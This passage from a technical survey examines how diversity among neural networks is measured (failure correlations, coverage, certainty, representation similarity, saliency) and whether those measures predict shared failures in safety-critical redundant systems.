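Sharkey and Sharkey applied the scale to networks that diagnosed faults in a simulated marine diesel engine from cylinder pressure, temperature or both. Networks that differed only in their starting weights had failure correlations above 0.92. For networks that used different kinds of sensor data, three-quarters of the correlations were within 0.05 of zero. Sharkey and Sharkey used these correlations to pick three networks that reached level 1 on 314 test examples. The majority was also right on all 100 examples of a second set.

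Sharkey and Sharkey stress that the level holds only for the test set, and one new input can lower it. In the engine study, each network was wrong on fewer than 2 percent of examples on average. Three independent networks with those error rates would share, on average, about 0.3 failures in 314 examples, so they would usually reach level 1 as well. The result is good evidence that the three networks' failures are not strongly correlated, but it doesn't show whether they are independent or moderately correlated.

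Also in 1997, Partridge and Krzanowski proposed two measures for groups of any size. They started from Littlewood and Miller's framework, according to Baudry and Monperrus (2014), in *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity*. The first measure, generalised diversity, is

GD = 1 − p(2)/p(1)

where p(1) is the probability that one network picked at random from the group fails on a random input, and p(2) is the probability that two networks picked at random both fail. It is 0 if the failure of one network always accompanies the failure of another, and 1 if no two networks ever fail together. Pair A scores 0.5 and pair B 0.8, so generalised diversity also prefers the pair that fails more often.

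The second measure, coincident failure diversity, uses only inputs on which at least one network fails. An input scores 1 if exactly one network fails and 0 if all fail, and the score falls in equal steps between these extremes as more networks fail. The measure is the average of these scores, or 0 by convention if no network ever fails.

### When a majority vote beats a single network

For three networks, the failure probability of a majority vote depends on three quantities. Suppose each network fails with probability p, each pair fails together with probability q, and all three fail together with probability t. The vote fails when at least two networks do. Adding up the three pairs gives 3q, but this counts every input that defeats all three networks three times instead of once, so the correct total is 3q − 2t. Voting therefore improves on a single network only if

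3q − 2t < p

With p = 0.01, q = 0.005 and t = 0.003, the vote fails with probability 0.015 − 0.006 = 0.009, so adding two networks reduces the failure probability by only a tenth. If the networks failed independently, the vote would fail with probability of about 0.0003, which is 30 times lower.

The next table shows the effect of changing only the term for triple failures, t, with p kept at 1 percent and q at 0.5 percent.

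| All three fail (t) | Majority vote fails | Generalised diversity | Coincident failure diversity | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.5% | 0.5 | 0.50 | 3 |
| 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.5 | 0.67 | 4 |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5 | 0.75 | 4 |

In the first row, no input makes all three networks fail, yet the majority vote is worse than a single network. Each pair's shared failures fall on different inputs, and the majority is wrong on every one of them. In the last row, all three pairs share failures on the same inputs, so the majority is wrong on fewer inputs. No pairwise measure can separate these cases, because every pair has the same failure statistics in every row. Generalised diversity cannot separate them either, and Sharkey and Sharkey's levels rank the worst triple highest. Only coincident failure diversity puts the three triples in the right order for majority voting. However, if the system brakes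 when any one of three detectors reports a pedestrian, it misses a pedestrian only when all three fail, which has probability t, and the first triple is the best.

### Coverage, certainty and Machida's condition

Researchers on N-version machine learning have defined their own measures from the same counts. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *NV-DNN*, used a distinguished error rate, which covers test cases that only one network gets wrong, and a mutual error rate, which covers those that all networks get wrong. For two networks, disagreement and double fault count these same cases, respectively. With three, neither rate includes the cases that exactly two networks get wrong, although a majority vote also fails on them. In the example with t = 0.003, these cases make up 0.6 percent of all inputs and two-thirds of the vote's failures.

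Also in 2019, Machida's *On the Diversity of Machine Learning Models for System Reliability* defined coverage as the share of test inputs that at least one model gets right, and certainty as the share that all models get right. Adding a model can never lower coverage or raise certainty. A rise in coverage therefore isn't evidence that a larger group is better, unless the system can pick out the right answer.

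One of Machida's tests shows that a system can lose much of its certainty without gaining any coverage. Machida gave one network four forms of each traffic-sign image: the original, a shifted copy, a rotated copy and a copy with added noise. On 45 stop signs, coverage stayed at 93 percent because the network misread the same three signs in every form. Certainty fell from 93 to 29 percent because the altered copies produced many new errors.

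Machida also generalized the three-version condition to models that are not equally reliable. Majority voting corrects the best model's errors on inputs where only that model is wrong, but introduces errors on inputs where it is right and the other two are both wrong. Voting therefore beats the best model only if the first group of inputs is larger than the second.

Three machine-learning models classified 10,000 test images of handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. A convolutional neural network made 109 errors, a random forest 293, and a support vector machine 296. All three were wrong on only 66 images, so coverage, the share of images that at least one model classified correctly, was 99.34 percent, higher than the best model's accuracy of 98.91 percent. Yet Machida calculated that majority voting would be right on only 98.07 percent of images, against 99.85 percent if the models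 had failed independently.

In the published counts, the neural network was the only model wrong on 20 images, and the vote corrects those errors. The other two models were both wrong on 104 images that the neural network got right, so the vote adds 104 errors. The total rises from 109 errors for the neural network alone to 193 with the vote.

Three neural networks with different architectures came closer to benefiting from a majority vote. They made 89, 109 and 155 errors, and the reported coverage and certainty imply that the vote would make 90, correcting 26 of the best network's errors and adding 27 others. This is still fewer than the networks' average of about 118, so the vote could be useful to an engineer who does not know in advance which network will be best in operation.

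### Do two wrong networks have to give the same wrong answer?

All the measures so far count a joint failure whenever both networks are wrong, even if their wrong answers differ. *Verification-Aided Deep Ensemble Selection* (2022) uses the same definition, but it uses a mathematical solver to check whether the small region around a correctly classified image contains any input that both networks misclassify.

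If a detector can only report "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian", two networks that are both wrong always give the same wrong answer. A network that reads speed limits can be wrong in many ways. If the limit is 50 and one network reads 30 while the other reads 80, the system can at least detect that something is wrong.

Whether the difference prevents harm depends on the voting rule. *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* (2020) tests a two-out-of-two voter, which accepts an answer only if both networks give it and otherwise reports "undecided". Wrong answers therefore pass only when they match. Machida likewise considers diverse models useful mainly for detecting errors, because when models disagree, at least one must be wrong.

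This can reverse the ranking of pairs A and B. Suppose the networks in pair A give the same wrong label on 40 of their 50 joint failures, and those in pair B on 20 of their 80. A two-out-of-two voter then produces 40 wrong outputs with pair A and 20 with pair B. It also reports "undecided" on 110 images with pair A and 700 with pair B. Pair B may be the better choice in a system that can stop safely and with little disruption, but a car that brakes at every disagreement would also be dangerous.

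*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses two rates to separate the two kinds of joint failure. The unconditional rate is the share of all cases in which every model gives the same wrong answer. The conditional rate is the same share, counted only among cases in which every model is wrong. In the example, the conditional rate is 80 percent for pair A and 25 percent for pair B, and the unconditional rates are 0.4 and 0.2 percent. The paper relies mainly on the conditional rate, so that accurate models do not look diverse just because they rarely fail. A safety calculation needs the unconditional rate, because it gives the frequency of undetected errors.

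Different wrong answers can still do harm in an aircraft, which cannot stop when its networks disagree. Two different answers can also lead to the same dangerous action. For example, if the speed limit is 50 and the networks read 80 and 100, either reading lets the car go too fast. An engineer should therefore compare the actions that the answers would cause as well as the labels. For a majority vote that accepts only matching answers, 3q − 2t is an upper limit on the probability of a wrong output, because it includes some inputs that produce no majority.

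### Counting errors object by object

Coverage and certainty were designed for networks that give one label per image. A street image may contain many objects, and a detector that finds nine of ten pedestrians has neither succeeded nor failed on the image as a whole. In October 2026 Nagao and Machida adapted both measures to count each object separately.

Their example is an image with a person, a bicycle and a dog. Two detectors both find the person, only one finds the bicycle and neither finds the dog. Coverage and certainty are both zero when counted by image, because neither detector found all three objects. When counted by object, coverage is 2/3 and certainty is 1/3.

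For each image, the method lists every real object and every false detection by any detector. Coverage is 1 minus the share of these items on which all detectors are wrong, averaged over all images, and certainty is 1 minus the share on which at least one is wrong. The table gives the results for different detectors on the simulated street images.

| Detectors | Coverage | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
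| 1 | 0.806 | 0.806 |
| 2 | 0.904 | 0.725 |
| 3 | 0.932 | 0.700 |
| 4 | 0.950 | 0.667 |
| 5 | 0.956 | 0.628 |

The second detector adds nearly 0.1 to coverage, and the fifth adds only 0.006. Nagao and Machida also ran one detector on images from up to five cameras, mounted 30 centimetres apart. Five cameras raised coverage to 0.903, about the same level as two different detectors reached with a single camera.

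They then compared all 21 pairs from a pool of seven detectors. The best pair, FCOS and SSD, which have different architectures, reached a coverage of 0.929. Pairs from within the YOLO family, a widely used series of fast detectors, reached only 0.845 to 0.855. Nagao and Machida conclude that mixing architectures reduces shared errors. In their own results, however, SSD combined with a YOLO detector scored 0.842 to 0.858, no better than two YOLO detectors, although the architectures differ. Different architectures are therefore a reason to test a pair, but they do not guarantee higher coverage.

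Their advice on choosing a third detector is less convincing. They recommend one that has low certainty with both existing detectors, and point out that RT-DETR, the best addition to FCOS and SSD, fits this description. By the same rule, YOLOv5n should have been the next best choice, but it came fourth of five. RetinaNet did better, although its certainty with FCOS was the highest of all the candidates. Low certainty can mean that a detector makes different errors from the others, or just that it makes many errors.

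The method can also inflate coverage because it counts false detections as items. Suppose an image shows four pedestrians and one detector finds three of them, for a coverage of 3/4. A second detector finds the same three, misses the same fourth and reports four pedestrians who are not there. The list now has eight items, and the missed pedestrian is the only one both detectors get wrong. Coverage therefore rises to 7/8, even though the second detector finds no pedestrian that the first missed. For a braking system, an engineer would have to calculate coverage for real pedestrians alone.

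### Do coverage and certainty bound reliability?

Nagao and Machida state that the reliability of the system lies between certainty and coverage for any voting strategy. They argue that no vote can recover an object that every detector got wrong or discard one that every detector got right. This is correct for rules that accept or reject each reported object and always follow a unanimous group, including the three rules they tested, but not for every rule.

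Some systems average the positions of overlapping boxes instead of choosing between them. Reliability can then exceed coverage, because the average can be correct even when both detectors are wrong. Nagao and Machida count a box as correct if the area it shares with the true box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. Suppose the true box is 10 units wide and 10 high, and two detectors report boxes of the right size that are 3 units too far to the right, one of them also 0.6 units too high and the other 0.6 too low. This ratio is 0.49 for each box, so both count as errors. Their average is still 3 units too far to the right but at the correct height, which raises the ratio to 0.54 and makes it correct. Nagao and Machida did not test averaging rules and leave open how useful their measures are for such rules.

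The upper bound can also fail for a system that withholds doubtful answers. Nagao and Machida define reliability as the probability that the system does not output errors, and their definition allows the system to discard outputs to prevent a failure. In the earlier example, both networks in pair B are wrong on 80 of 10,000 images, so the pair's coverage is 99.2 percent. With a two-out-of-two voter, the pair outputs a wrong label on only 20 images, so its reliability by this definition is 99.8 percent, which is above the bound. The bound would hold again if every withheld answer counted as a failure, as it might for an aircraft that cannot stop.

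The simulator experiments do not test the bounds because they report mean average precision, not the probability of an error-free output. Every reported score for a group of detectors is below the group's certainty, which would contradict the lower bound if mean average precision measured reliability. For rules to which the bounds do apply, the five detectors' reliability could be anywhere from 0.628 to 0.956, so between 4 and 37 percent of the items in an average image could be wrong.

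## Does a higher diversity score mean a more reliable system?

A higher diversity score does not always mean a more reliable system. If a system averages its networks' numerical predictions, more diversity provably makes it more reliable, as long as the individual networks don't become less accurate. When each network's output is either right or wrong, disagreement can help or harm reliability, depending on which networks are right.

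### Averaging numerical predictions

Suppose two networks estimate the distance to a pedestrian and the car uses the average of their estimates. The true distance is 10 metres, and the networks predict 8 and 13. Their squared errors are 4 and 9, with a mean of 6.5. The average prediction is 10.5, and its squared error is only 0.25. Each prediction lies 2.5 metres from the average, so the spread, defined as the mean squared distance from the average prediction, is 6.25. These numbers fit together exactly:

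error of the average = mean individual error − spread

0.25 = 6.5 − 6.25

Anders Krogh and Jesper Vedelsby proved in 1994 that this equation holds for any number of networks and any predictions. Spread is never negative, so the error of the average can never exceed the mean individual error. If the two networks had predicted 12 and 13, the mean individual error would still be 6.5, but the spread would be only 0.25, so the error of the average would be 6.25.

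The guarantee applies only while the mean individual error stays the same. If the networks instead predict 5 and 16, the spread rises to 30.25, nearly five times its original value. But both networks are now less accurate, which raises the mean individual error to 30.5 and leaves the error of the average at 0.25.

Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, extended the equation to other ways of scoring errors. One is cross-entropy, the usual training score for networks that output a probability for each class, although the equation then requires a particular way of combining the probabilities, a normalised geometric mean. They also split the individual error into bias, the error of a network's typical prediction over many training runs, and variance, the scatter between runs. Apart from noise in the labels, this gives

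expected error = average bias + average variance − diversity

In one experiment by Wood and colleagues, on handwritten digits, networks with 20 hidden units had much higher diversity than networks with 100. The group of larger networks still had the lower error because its members were individually much better. They conclude that designers should manage a trade-off between the three terms instead of maximising diversity.

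### When disagreement helps and when it harms

A car must either brake or not, so it cannot average its networks' decisions. For answers that are either right or wrong, Wood and colleagues prove that the gain from combining networks always depends on the correct answer, whatever the voting rule. Suppose two of three detectors report a pedestrian and the third does not. A majority vote corrects the third detector's error if a pedestrian is there, but overrides its correct answer if the road is empty. The detectors' outputs are the same in both cases, so an engineer who sees only those outputs cannot calculate what voting has gained.

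For two detectors under the either-of-two rule, the effect is easy to work out. When a pedestrian is present, every disagreement means that one detector has caught what the other missed. On an empty road, every disagreement is a false alarm. This gives

missed pedestrians = mean individual miss rate − half the disagreement

false alarms = mean individual false-alarm rate + half the disagreement

The more diverse of two pairs can still miss more pedestrians because, by the first equation, its extra disagreement may not make up for its networks' higher individual miss rates.

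Brown and Kuncheva (2010), in *"Good" and "Bad" Diversity in Majority Vote Ensembles*, derived a similar equation for majority voting between two classes. They count how many members disagree with the vote, separately for inputs where the vote is right and inputs where it is wrong:

error of the vote = mean individual error − good diversity + bad diversity

Good diversity is the average share of members that disagree with the majority vote when the vote is correct, so their mistakes do no harm. Bad diversity is the same share when the vote is wrong and the majority overrules members that were right.

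Brown and Kuncheva describe the best and worst cases for three classifiers that are each right 60 percent of the time. In the best case, exactly two are right on 90 percent of inputs and none is right on the other 10 percent. In the worst case, exactly one is right on 60 percent of inputs and all three are right on the other 40 percent. The table also includes identical and independent classifiers.

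| Three classifiers, each wrong 40% of the time | Average disagreement | Good diversity | Bad diversity | Vote is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40% |
| Independent | 0.48 | 0.144 | 0.096 | 35.2% |
| Best case | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 | 10% |
| Worst case | 0.40 | 0 | 0.20 | 60% |

The worst-case classifiers disagree often, yet voting makes them less reliable than three identical copies. With three classifiers, the average disagreement is twice the sum of good and bad diversity, whereas the gain from voting is good diversity minus bad diversity. A high disagreement score therefore means that voting has a large effect, but that effect can be good or bad.

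Majority voting can lower accuracy even when classifiers disagree more than independent ones would. Kuncheva and Whitaker give an example with three classifiers that are each right on 18 of 30 inputs. Their average disagreement is 0.51, above the 0.48 expected under independence, and their average correlation is slightly negative. The majority vote is right on 17 inputs, one fewer than each classifier alone.

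### How well did ten measures predict the gain from voting?

Kuncheva and Whitaker tested ten diversity measures in four experiments. They used rank correlation, which is 1 when two quantities rank the teams of classifiers in the same order, −1 when they rank them in opposite orders, and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. The table shows the correlations without their signs because on some measures a low value means high diversity.

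| Experiment | Teams | Correlation between measures | Correlation with the result of combining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated classifiers, all pairs about equally dependent | Up to 315 in each of 6 settings | At least 0.95 | 0.94 to 0.99 |
| Every possible team of three with 60% accuracy on 30 inputs | 563 | At least 0.94 | 0.51 to 0.74 |
| Classifiers for breast cancer data, each given different features | 14,700 | 0.26 to 1.00 | 0.17 to 0.38 |
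| Classifiers trained on resampled data or generated at random | 500 in each of 6 settings | 0.56 to 0.97 on average | 0.08 to 0.30 on average |

The last column shows the gain from majority voting over the best single classifier for the first three experiments, and the accuracy of the combined output for the fourth.

The measures predicted the gain almost perfectly in the simulation, where Kuncheva and Whitaker designed the teams to range from strongly complementary to identical. They predicted it less well when some pairs in a team could be more dependent than others. On the breast cancer data, most of the measures still agreed closely with one another, but none was much use for predicting the gain. Agreement between the measures is therefore not evidence that they measure reliability.

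The real data in the breast cancer experiment were a hard test because voting changed accuracy only slightly, and the measures may be unable to detect such small changes. But Kuncheva and Whitaker expected practical problems to be like this. They still thought it right to aim for classifiers that differ, but considered measuring the difference an unsolved problem.

Double fault, the share of inputs on which two classifiers are both wrong, did much better in one setting. For neural networks that classified speech sounds, its correlation with the accuracy of the majority vote was −0.95. Double fault reflects accuracy as well as diversity, since inaccurate classifiers are more often wrong together. Shipp and Kuncheva compared ten measures with ten ways of combining classifiers on two benchmark data sets. Only double fault and the measure of difficulty correlated reasonably well with majority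 voting, which did not surprise them because both measures are indirectly connected to accuracy.

Durrant and Lim (2020), in *A Diversity-aware Model for Majority Vote Ensemble Accuracy*, use extensive experiments to dispute earlier findings of no clear link between diversity measures and accuracy. The two positions are easier to reconcile if we consider what an engineer knows besides the score, because a failure correlation is informative about joint failures only when the individual error rates are also known.

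### Revised measures for deep networks

In *Boosting Ensemble Accuracy by Revisiting Ensemble Diversity Metrics*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2021) tested the older measures on deep networks and proposed replacements. They used ten networks for each of two image collections, CIFAR-10 (small images in 10 classes) and ImageNet (larger images in 1,000 classes). Ten networks can form 1,013 teams of two or more, and each team averaged its members' outputs. On ImageNet, they used six older measures to select teams with above-average diversity. Four of the six selected a team that was only 61.39 percent accurate, about ten percentage points below the average single network.

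They changed the scores in two main ways. They compared only teams of the same size, and they calculated each score from the images that one member, the focal model, gets wrong. They repeated the calculation with each member as the focal model and averaged the results. The second change brings the score closer to what a safety engineer needs, because it measures how the other networks behave when one has failed.

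Wu and colleagues used the revised form of generalised diversity to select 539 ImageNet teams, of which 504 were at least as accurate as the best single network in the pool. The least accurate team reached 75.27 percent. The result was much weaker on CIFAR-10, where only 66 of 443 selected teams matched the best single network. Most of these 443 teams were also less accurate than their own best member.

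These figures do not show how well the revised scores work alone, because the selection method also uses each team's measured accuracy. It sorts teams into two clusters by score and accuracy together, then uses the clusters to set a cut-off for the score. An engineer who has already measured every team's accuracy could simply choose the most accurate team. The method is meant to raise average accuracy, so it does not estimate how often all members of a team fail together.

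Useful differences are still hard to separate from extra errors, even in more recent work such as Nagao and Machida's 2026 study of object detectors.

### Training networks to differ

If diversity is useful, an obvious idea is to reward it during training. Negative correlation learning, which dates from the 1990s, penalises a network when its errors are correlated with those of the others. For numerical predictions, later researchers showed that this is equivalent, up to a scaling factor, to rewarding spread. The training objective, which the training procedure tries to make as small as possible, can be written as

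mean individual error − β × spread

The designer chooses β. At β = 0, each network learns independently. At β = 1, the objective is the error of the average prediction, so the networks train as one system.

Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, found that joint training works worse in practice than independent training, even though it optimises exactly what the system will use. On ImageNet, independent training gave higher accuracy in all eight combinations of architecture and team size they tested, by between 4 and 14 percentage points. Five ResNet-18 networks, for example, reached 68.10 percent when trained independently and 62.74 percent when trained jointly.

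Jeffares and colleagues call the cause learner collusion. Suppose the true distance is again 10 metres and two networks predict 10 − k and 10 + k. Their mean individual error and their spread are both k², so the objective is (1 − β) × k². When β is below 1, training pushes k towards zero. At β = 1, the objective is zero for any k, so nothing stops the two predictions from drifting apart. Above 1, training can reduce the objective without limit by increasing k, which makes both networks less accurate.

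A pair with k = 5 has a high diversity score, but each network corrects only the mistake that training has built into the other. This defeats the purpose of redundancy. If one network stops working, the car is left with an estimate of 5 or 15 metres for a pedestrian 10 metres away.

Jeffares and colleagues looked for this effect in four sets of numerical prediction tasks:

- As β approached 1, diversity rose sharply, often to well above the squared error of the combined prediction.
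- Each network's predictions included a constant offset from the group's average. Removing these offsets left the combined prediction unchanged but typically eliminated about half of the diversity at β = 1.
- When they removed some of the networks at random after training, the error rose far more for networks trained with β near 1 than for the others.

The third test is also useful to a safety engineer because it directly measures whether the system can keep working after losing a version.

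For classifiers, a further problem is that the effect of training methods that encourage or discourage diversity can depend on the size of the networks. *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2023) reports this result for four such methods, used to train 574 groups of three or four networks.

| Change in training | Small networks | Large networks |
|---|---|---|
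| Encourage diversity | Better in 73% of 86 groups | Worse in 61% of 134 groups, no significant change in 29% |
| Discourage diversity | Worse in 56% of 82 groups | Similar or better in 74% of 149 groups |

On ImageNet, three ResNet-18 networks reached 71.49 percent with ordinary training and 70.16 percent with the strongest encouragement of diversity.

Abe and colleagues explain the difference by the share of predictions that are already correct and confident. If every network in a group gives the correct class a probability near 1, they can be made to disagree only by making at least one of them less confident or wrong. Training cannot limit this disagreement to the test images the networks would get wrong, because nobody knows in advance which those are. Abe and colleagues found that an ordinary group would have correctly classified most of the images on which networks encouraged to disagree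 did so most. This was true of small networks too, but they make more predictions that are uncertain or wrong, which disagreement can improve. Large networks that predict numbers can also benefit, since one network's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate.

This suggests a second way training can raise a diversity score without preventing any joint failure. Suppose two detectors each miss 100 of 10,000 pedestrians, with 50 missed by both. Training for diversity then makes each detector miss another 100 pedestrians that both used to find, with no overlap between the new misses.

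| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Each detector misses | 1% | 2% |
| Disagreement | 1% | 3% |
| Correlation | 0.49 | 0.23 |
| Generalised diversity | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Both detectors miss | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Every diversity score in the table has improved, but the car misses as many pedestrians as before under the either-of-two rule, and each detector is a worse backup for the other. Under this rule, training reduces joint misses only if disagreement rises by more than twice the increase in the mean miss rate. A designer could accept somewhat less accurate detectors if that condition were met. Abe and colleagues measured accuracy and other average scores, so their results do not rule out a reduction in joint misses, but an engineer would have to demonstrate it by counting joint misses on images not used in training.

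### One large network or several?

The computing power that runs several networks could instead run one larger network. Earlier researchers had argued that a group of networks offers more than accuracy, because its members should disagree on unfamiliar inputs, warning the system that it may be wrong. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) challenged this in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* by comparing four ResNet-18 networks with one larger network on CIFAR-10. The two options achieved nearly the same Brier score, which measures how close predicted probabilities are to the correct answers. The group improved over a single ResNet-18 on largely the same images as the larger network did.

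Abe and colleagues also tested disagreement as a warning signal. Networks disagreed more on unfamiliar images, but each network was also individually less certain about them. Among images with the same level of individual uncertainty, disagreement was almost the same for familiar and unfamiliar ones. They conclude that a suitably chosen larger network can match a group in accuracy, in estimating its own uncertainty and in robustness to changed data.

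This is a strong argument against using several networks just to improve average performance, but it does not settle whether they reduce rare dangerous failures. Suppose a large detector misses 0.8 percent of pedestrians, while each of two smaller ones misses 1.5 percent. If both smaller detectors miss the same 0.5 percent, the pair is safer under the either-of-two rule, though it may raise more false alarms. If they both miss the same 1 percent, the large detector is safer. Each detector's average score is the same in both cases.

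A benchmark average can also hide differences that matter for safety. Suppose one design makes a certain dangerous error on 1 image in a million and another makes it on 100 in a million. In a test of 10,000 images, the expected number of such errors is 0.01 for the first and 1 for the second. The error would barely affect either average score, although the second design makes it 100 times as often. A single network also has no second output that could reveal a confident error, and no backup if it stops working.

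An engineer can combine the two approaches by using several large networks. In the 2023 study, Abe and colleagues formed more than 1,000 groups of four networks with different architectures or training methods but similar accuracy. These mixed groups were slightly better than groups of identical designs whose members were equally accurate, but the best groups consisted of the most accurate networks, even though those networks gave very similar predictions.

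A more diverse pair of networks can fail together more often than a less diverse pair. Two networks that each fail on 1 percent of inputs, with a failure correlation of 0.2, fail together on about 21 inputs in 10,000. Two more accurate networks that each fail on 0.3 percent, with a correlation of 0.5, fail together on about 15. The second pair is less diverse but safer under the either-of-two rule, where the system fails only if both networks fail. If the second pair's correlation were 0.8, they would fail together on about 24 inputs in 10,000, and the first pair would be safer.

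## Can diversity be measured without counting shared failures?

Engineers can measure several things related to shared failures without counting the failures, but nobody has shown that any of them predicts shared failures well enough to replace the count.

Researchers want a substitute for counting shared failures because good networks rarely fail. If two detectors both miss one pedestrian in a million, a test on 10,000 labelled images will almost certainly contain no joint miss, so a measure based on shared errors would have no data. Labels are also expensive, because a person usually has to check each image. A measure that needs no labels could use the many unlabelled images that test cars record. One that needs only design documents could be used before anyone trains a network.

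### Checklists of development differences

A checklist records whether the versions differ in training data, architecture, development team and software tools, and the simplest score is the number of differences. In Littlewood and Miller's model, these differences matter because versions developed by different methods can tend to fail on different inputs.

Rosales, Munoz and Paulitsch (2023), in *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity*, warn against confusing independent development with diverse design, since separate teams can make the same choices. They also point out that a programmer decides how a program recognises a dangerous situation, but nobody directly decides how a neural network recognises a pedestrian. That depends on the architecture, the data and the training procedure together, so a checklist records only indirect causes of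 the differences that matter.

Some evidence suggests that the items on such a list affect errors. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (2021) reports that disagreement between networks grows as their training methods diverge, with a new random seed as the smallest change and a different dataset as the largest. But a count of differences weights them all equally, even though a difference may have no effect, as Nagao and Machida's pairs of SSD and YOLO detectors showed.

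### Similarity inside the networks

When a network processes an image, each neuron produces a number called its activation. The activations in one layer are the network's internal representation of the image. One might expect two networks with similar representations to make similar mistakes.

Comparing the networks neuron by neuron does not work, because the order of neurons is arbitrary and the layers may differ in size. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) instead compares how the two networks relate the images to one another. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, describe it in a survey of similarity measures. The standard version has four steps:

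1. Run both networks on the same images and record the activations of one layer in each. The images need no labels.
2. Subtract each neuron's average activation over all the images.
3. For every pair of images, multiply their activations neuron by neuron and add up the products. This gives each network a table of similarities between images.
4. Compare the two tables. If their entries for images i and j are K(i,j) and L(i,j), then

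CKA = sum of K(i,j) × L(i,j) / √(sum of K(i,j)² × sum of L(i,j)²)

The result lies between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the two tables are the same apart from scale.

Suppose one neuron responds to pedestrians and another to daylight.

| Image | Pedestrian neuron | Daylight neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian by day | 1 | 1 |
| Pedestrian at night | 1 | −1 |
| Empty road by day | −1 | 1 |
| Empty road at night | −1 | −1 |

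If one network's layer contains only the pedestrian neuron and the second network's layer contains only the daylight neuron, CKA is 0. If the second network's layer contains both neurons, CKA is 0.71, but the two networks can still produce exactly the same outputs, because the second network's final layer can give the daylight neuron zero weight.

### Alike inside, different errors

Two networks can also have identical representations and make different errors. Suppose two detectors both compute one score for how strongly an image shows a head and another for how strongly it shows legs. Detector 1's final layer uses only the head score, and detector 2's uses only the leg score. CKA between the layers that compute these scores is 1. Detector 1 misses a person whose head is hidden by an umbrella, and detector 2 misses a person whose legs are hidden by a parked car. Both miss a person under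 a blanket. How often they fail together depends on how often the head and legs are both hidden, which CKA does not measure.

Something similar happens in real networks. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, studied image classifiers trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to their inputs. On ImageNet, more resistant networks had more similar representations, but their predictions agreed less often. For the most resistant networks, three of the four similarity measures gave higher scores on images where the predictions disagreed than on images where they agreed.

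The researchers then replaced the final layers with newly trained ones. The new networks were less accurate, which would normally reduce agreement, yet most pairs agreed more often. Much of the disagreement had therefore come from the final layers. Internal similarity did not rise consistently with this kind of training on two other image collections, so even that relation depends on the data.

### Different inside, the same errors

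A small change to a network can produce the reverse case. Suppose we use the layer with both neurons in the table, multiply the pedestrian neuron's activation by 10, and divide the next layer's weight on it by 10. The two changes cancel, so the altered network gives the same output as the original for every input. It offers no protection against the original's mistakes, but CKA between the original and altered layers is only 0.71.

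Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, prove that in networks with two linear layers, the same function can arise from almost any internal representation. They illustrate this with a network whose representations of a set of items form the outline of an elephant. But they also find that if a network's output has to stay accurate when its weights are slightly disturbed, its representations must reflect the task. Representations may therefore be more informative in some trained networks than the first result suggests.

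Other similarity measures ignore any linear change that a later layer could reverse, so they would correctly treat the altered network as a copy. But according to the survey, they can rate very different representations as equivalent when a layer has more neurons than there are test images. Klabunde and colleagues conclude that measures of internal and output similarity cannot generally be expected to correlate.

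Wald, Ulrich and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring new ways*, tested whether networks with different internal representations also make different errors. They trained one network on CIFAR-10, then trained a second with a penalty for activations in a chosen layer that a linear formula could predict from the first network's. This made the representations in some layers almost completely dissimilar. Kappa, the agreement between the networks' errors beyond chance, fell only from 52 percent to 44–46 percent, depending on the layer.

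At the reported accuracies, the best of these results implies that both networks were wrong on about 2.5 percent of images, compared with 2.9 percent for ordinary pairs. If the networks failed independently, the figure would be about 0.3 percent. The method reduced joint failures slightly, with little loss of individual accuracy, but an engineer who judged the pair by its internal dissimilarity would greatly overestimate its protection against shared failures.

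*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) gives researchers a standard way to test measures of internal similarity. It compares 24 measures in six tests, because no general ground truth exists for how similar two networks are. One test takes ten networks that differ only in their random seed and checks whether pairs with less similar representations also give more different outputs. *From Layers to Networks* (Khandaita and Gerken, 2026) extends the similarity measure CKA to combine several layers and reports the best results so far in several of the language and vision settings. Even a perfect score on this test would not be enough for a safety calculation, because two networks that always give the same output may both be right or both be wrong.

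### Similarity of the evidence behind a decision

A third kind of substitute compares the parts of an image that influence each network's answer. *Saliency Diversified Deep Ensemble for Robustness to Adversaries* (2021) defines a saliency map by how much the score for the correct class would change if each pixel changed slightly. This definition uses the correct label, but an engineer can also calculate a map for the class the network predicts. The engineer can then compare two networks' maps pixel by pixel.

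If one detector relies on heads and another on legs, a single obstruction is less likely to make both fail. Their saliency maps would differ even though CKA is 1, because the maps depend on the whole network, including its final layer. *Diversifying Deep Ensembles* (2023) reports that, on four image datasets, networks with more similar maps usually make the same predictions more often. However, agreement includes cases where every network is right, so this result does not show that similar maps predict shared errors.

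Rosales and colleagues compared saliency with disagreement more directly. They combined 14 image classifiers into all 364 groups of three and measured how much more accurate each group's averaged output was than its best member. Groups with more varied saliency maps tended to gain more accuracy, while groups with more disagreement tended to gain less. But on corrupted images, such as those with simulated water drops, the average accuracy of the members predicted the gain better than either diversity measure. An engineer who already knows each network's accuracy may therefore learn little from the maps.

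Saliency maps can also differ for reasons that have little to do with failures. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) compared models that differed only in the randomness of their training. Two such models' explanations of the same input were usually only two to three times as similar as one model's explanations of randomly chosen inputs. Yet Sharkey and Sharkey found with their engine data that networks that differ only in their starting weights can make nearly the same errors. Different maps are therefore weak evidence of different failures unless an engineer first measures how much maps vary between networks that fail together.

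### Compressing the outputs of language models

Language models produce long texts, which contain more information about how a model works than a single label does. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Ross Tieman and Evan Markou, September 2026) used file compression to compare 38 models without looking at their errors. The idea is that models that produce text in similar ways may also make similar mistakes.

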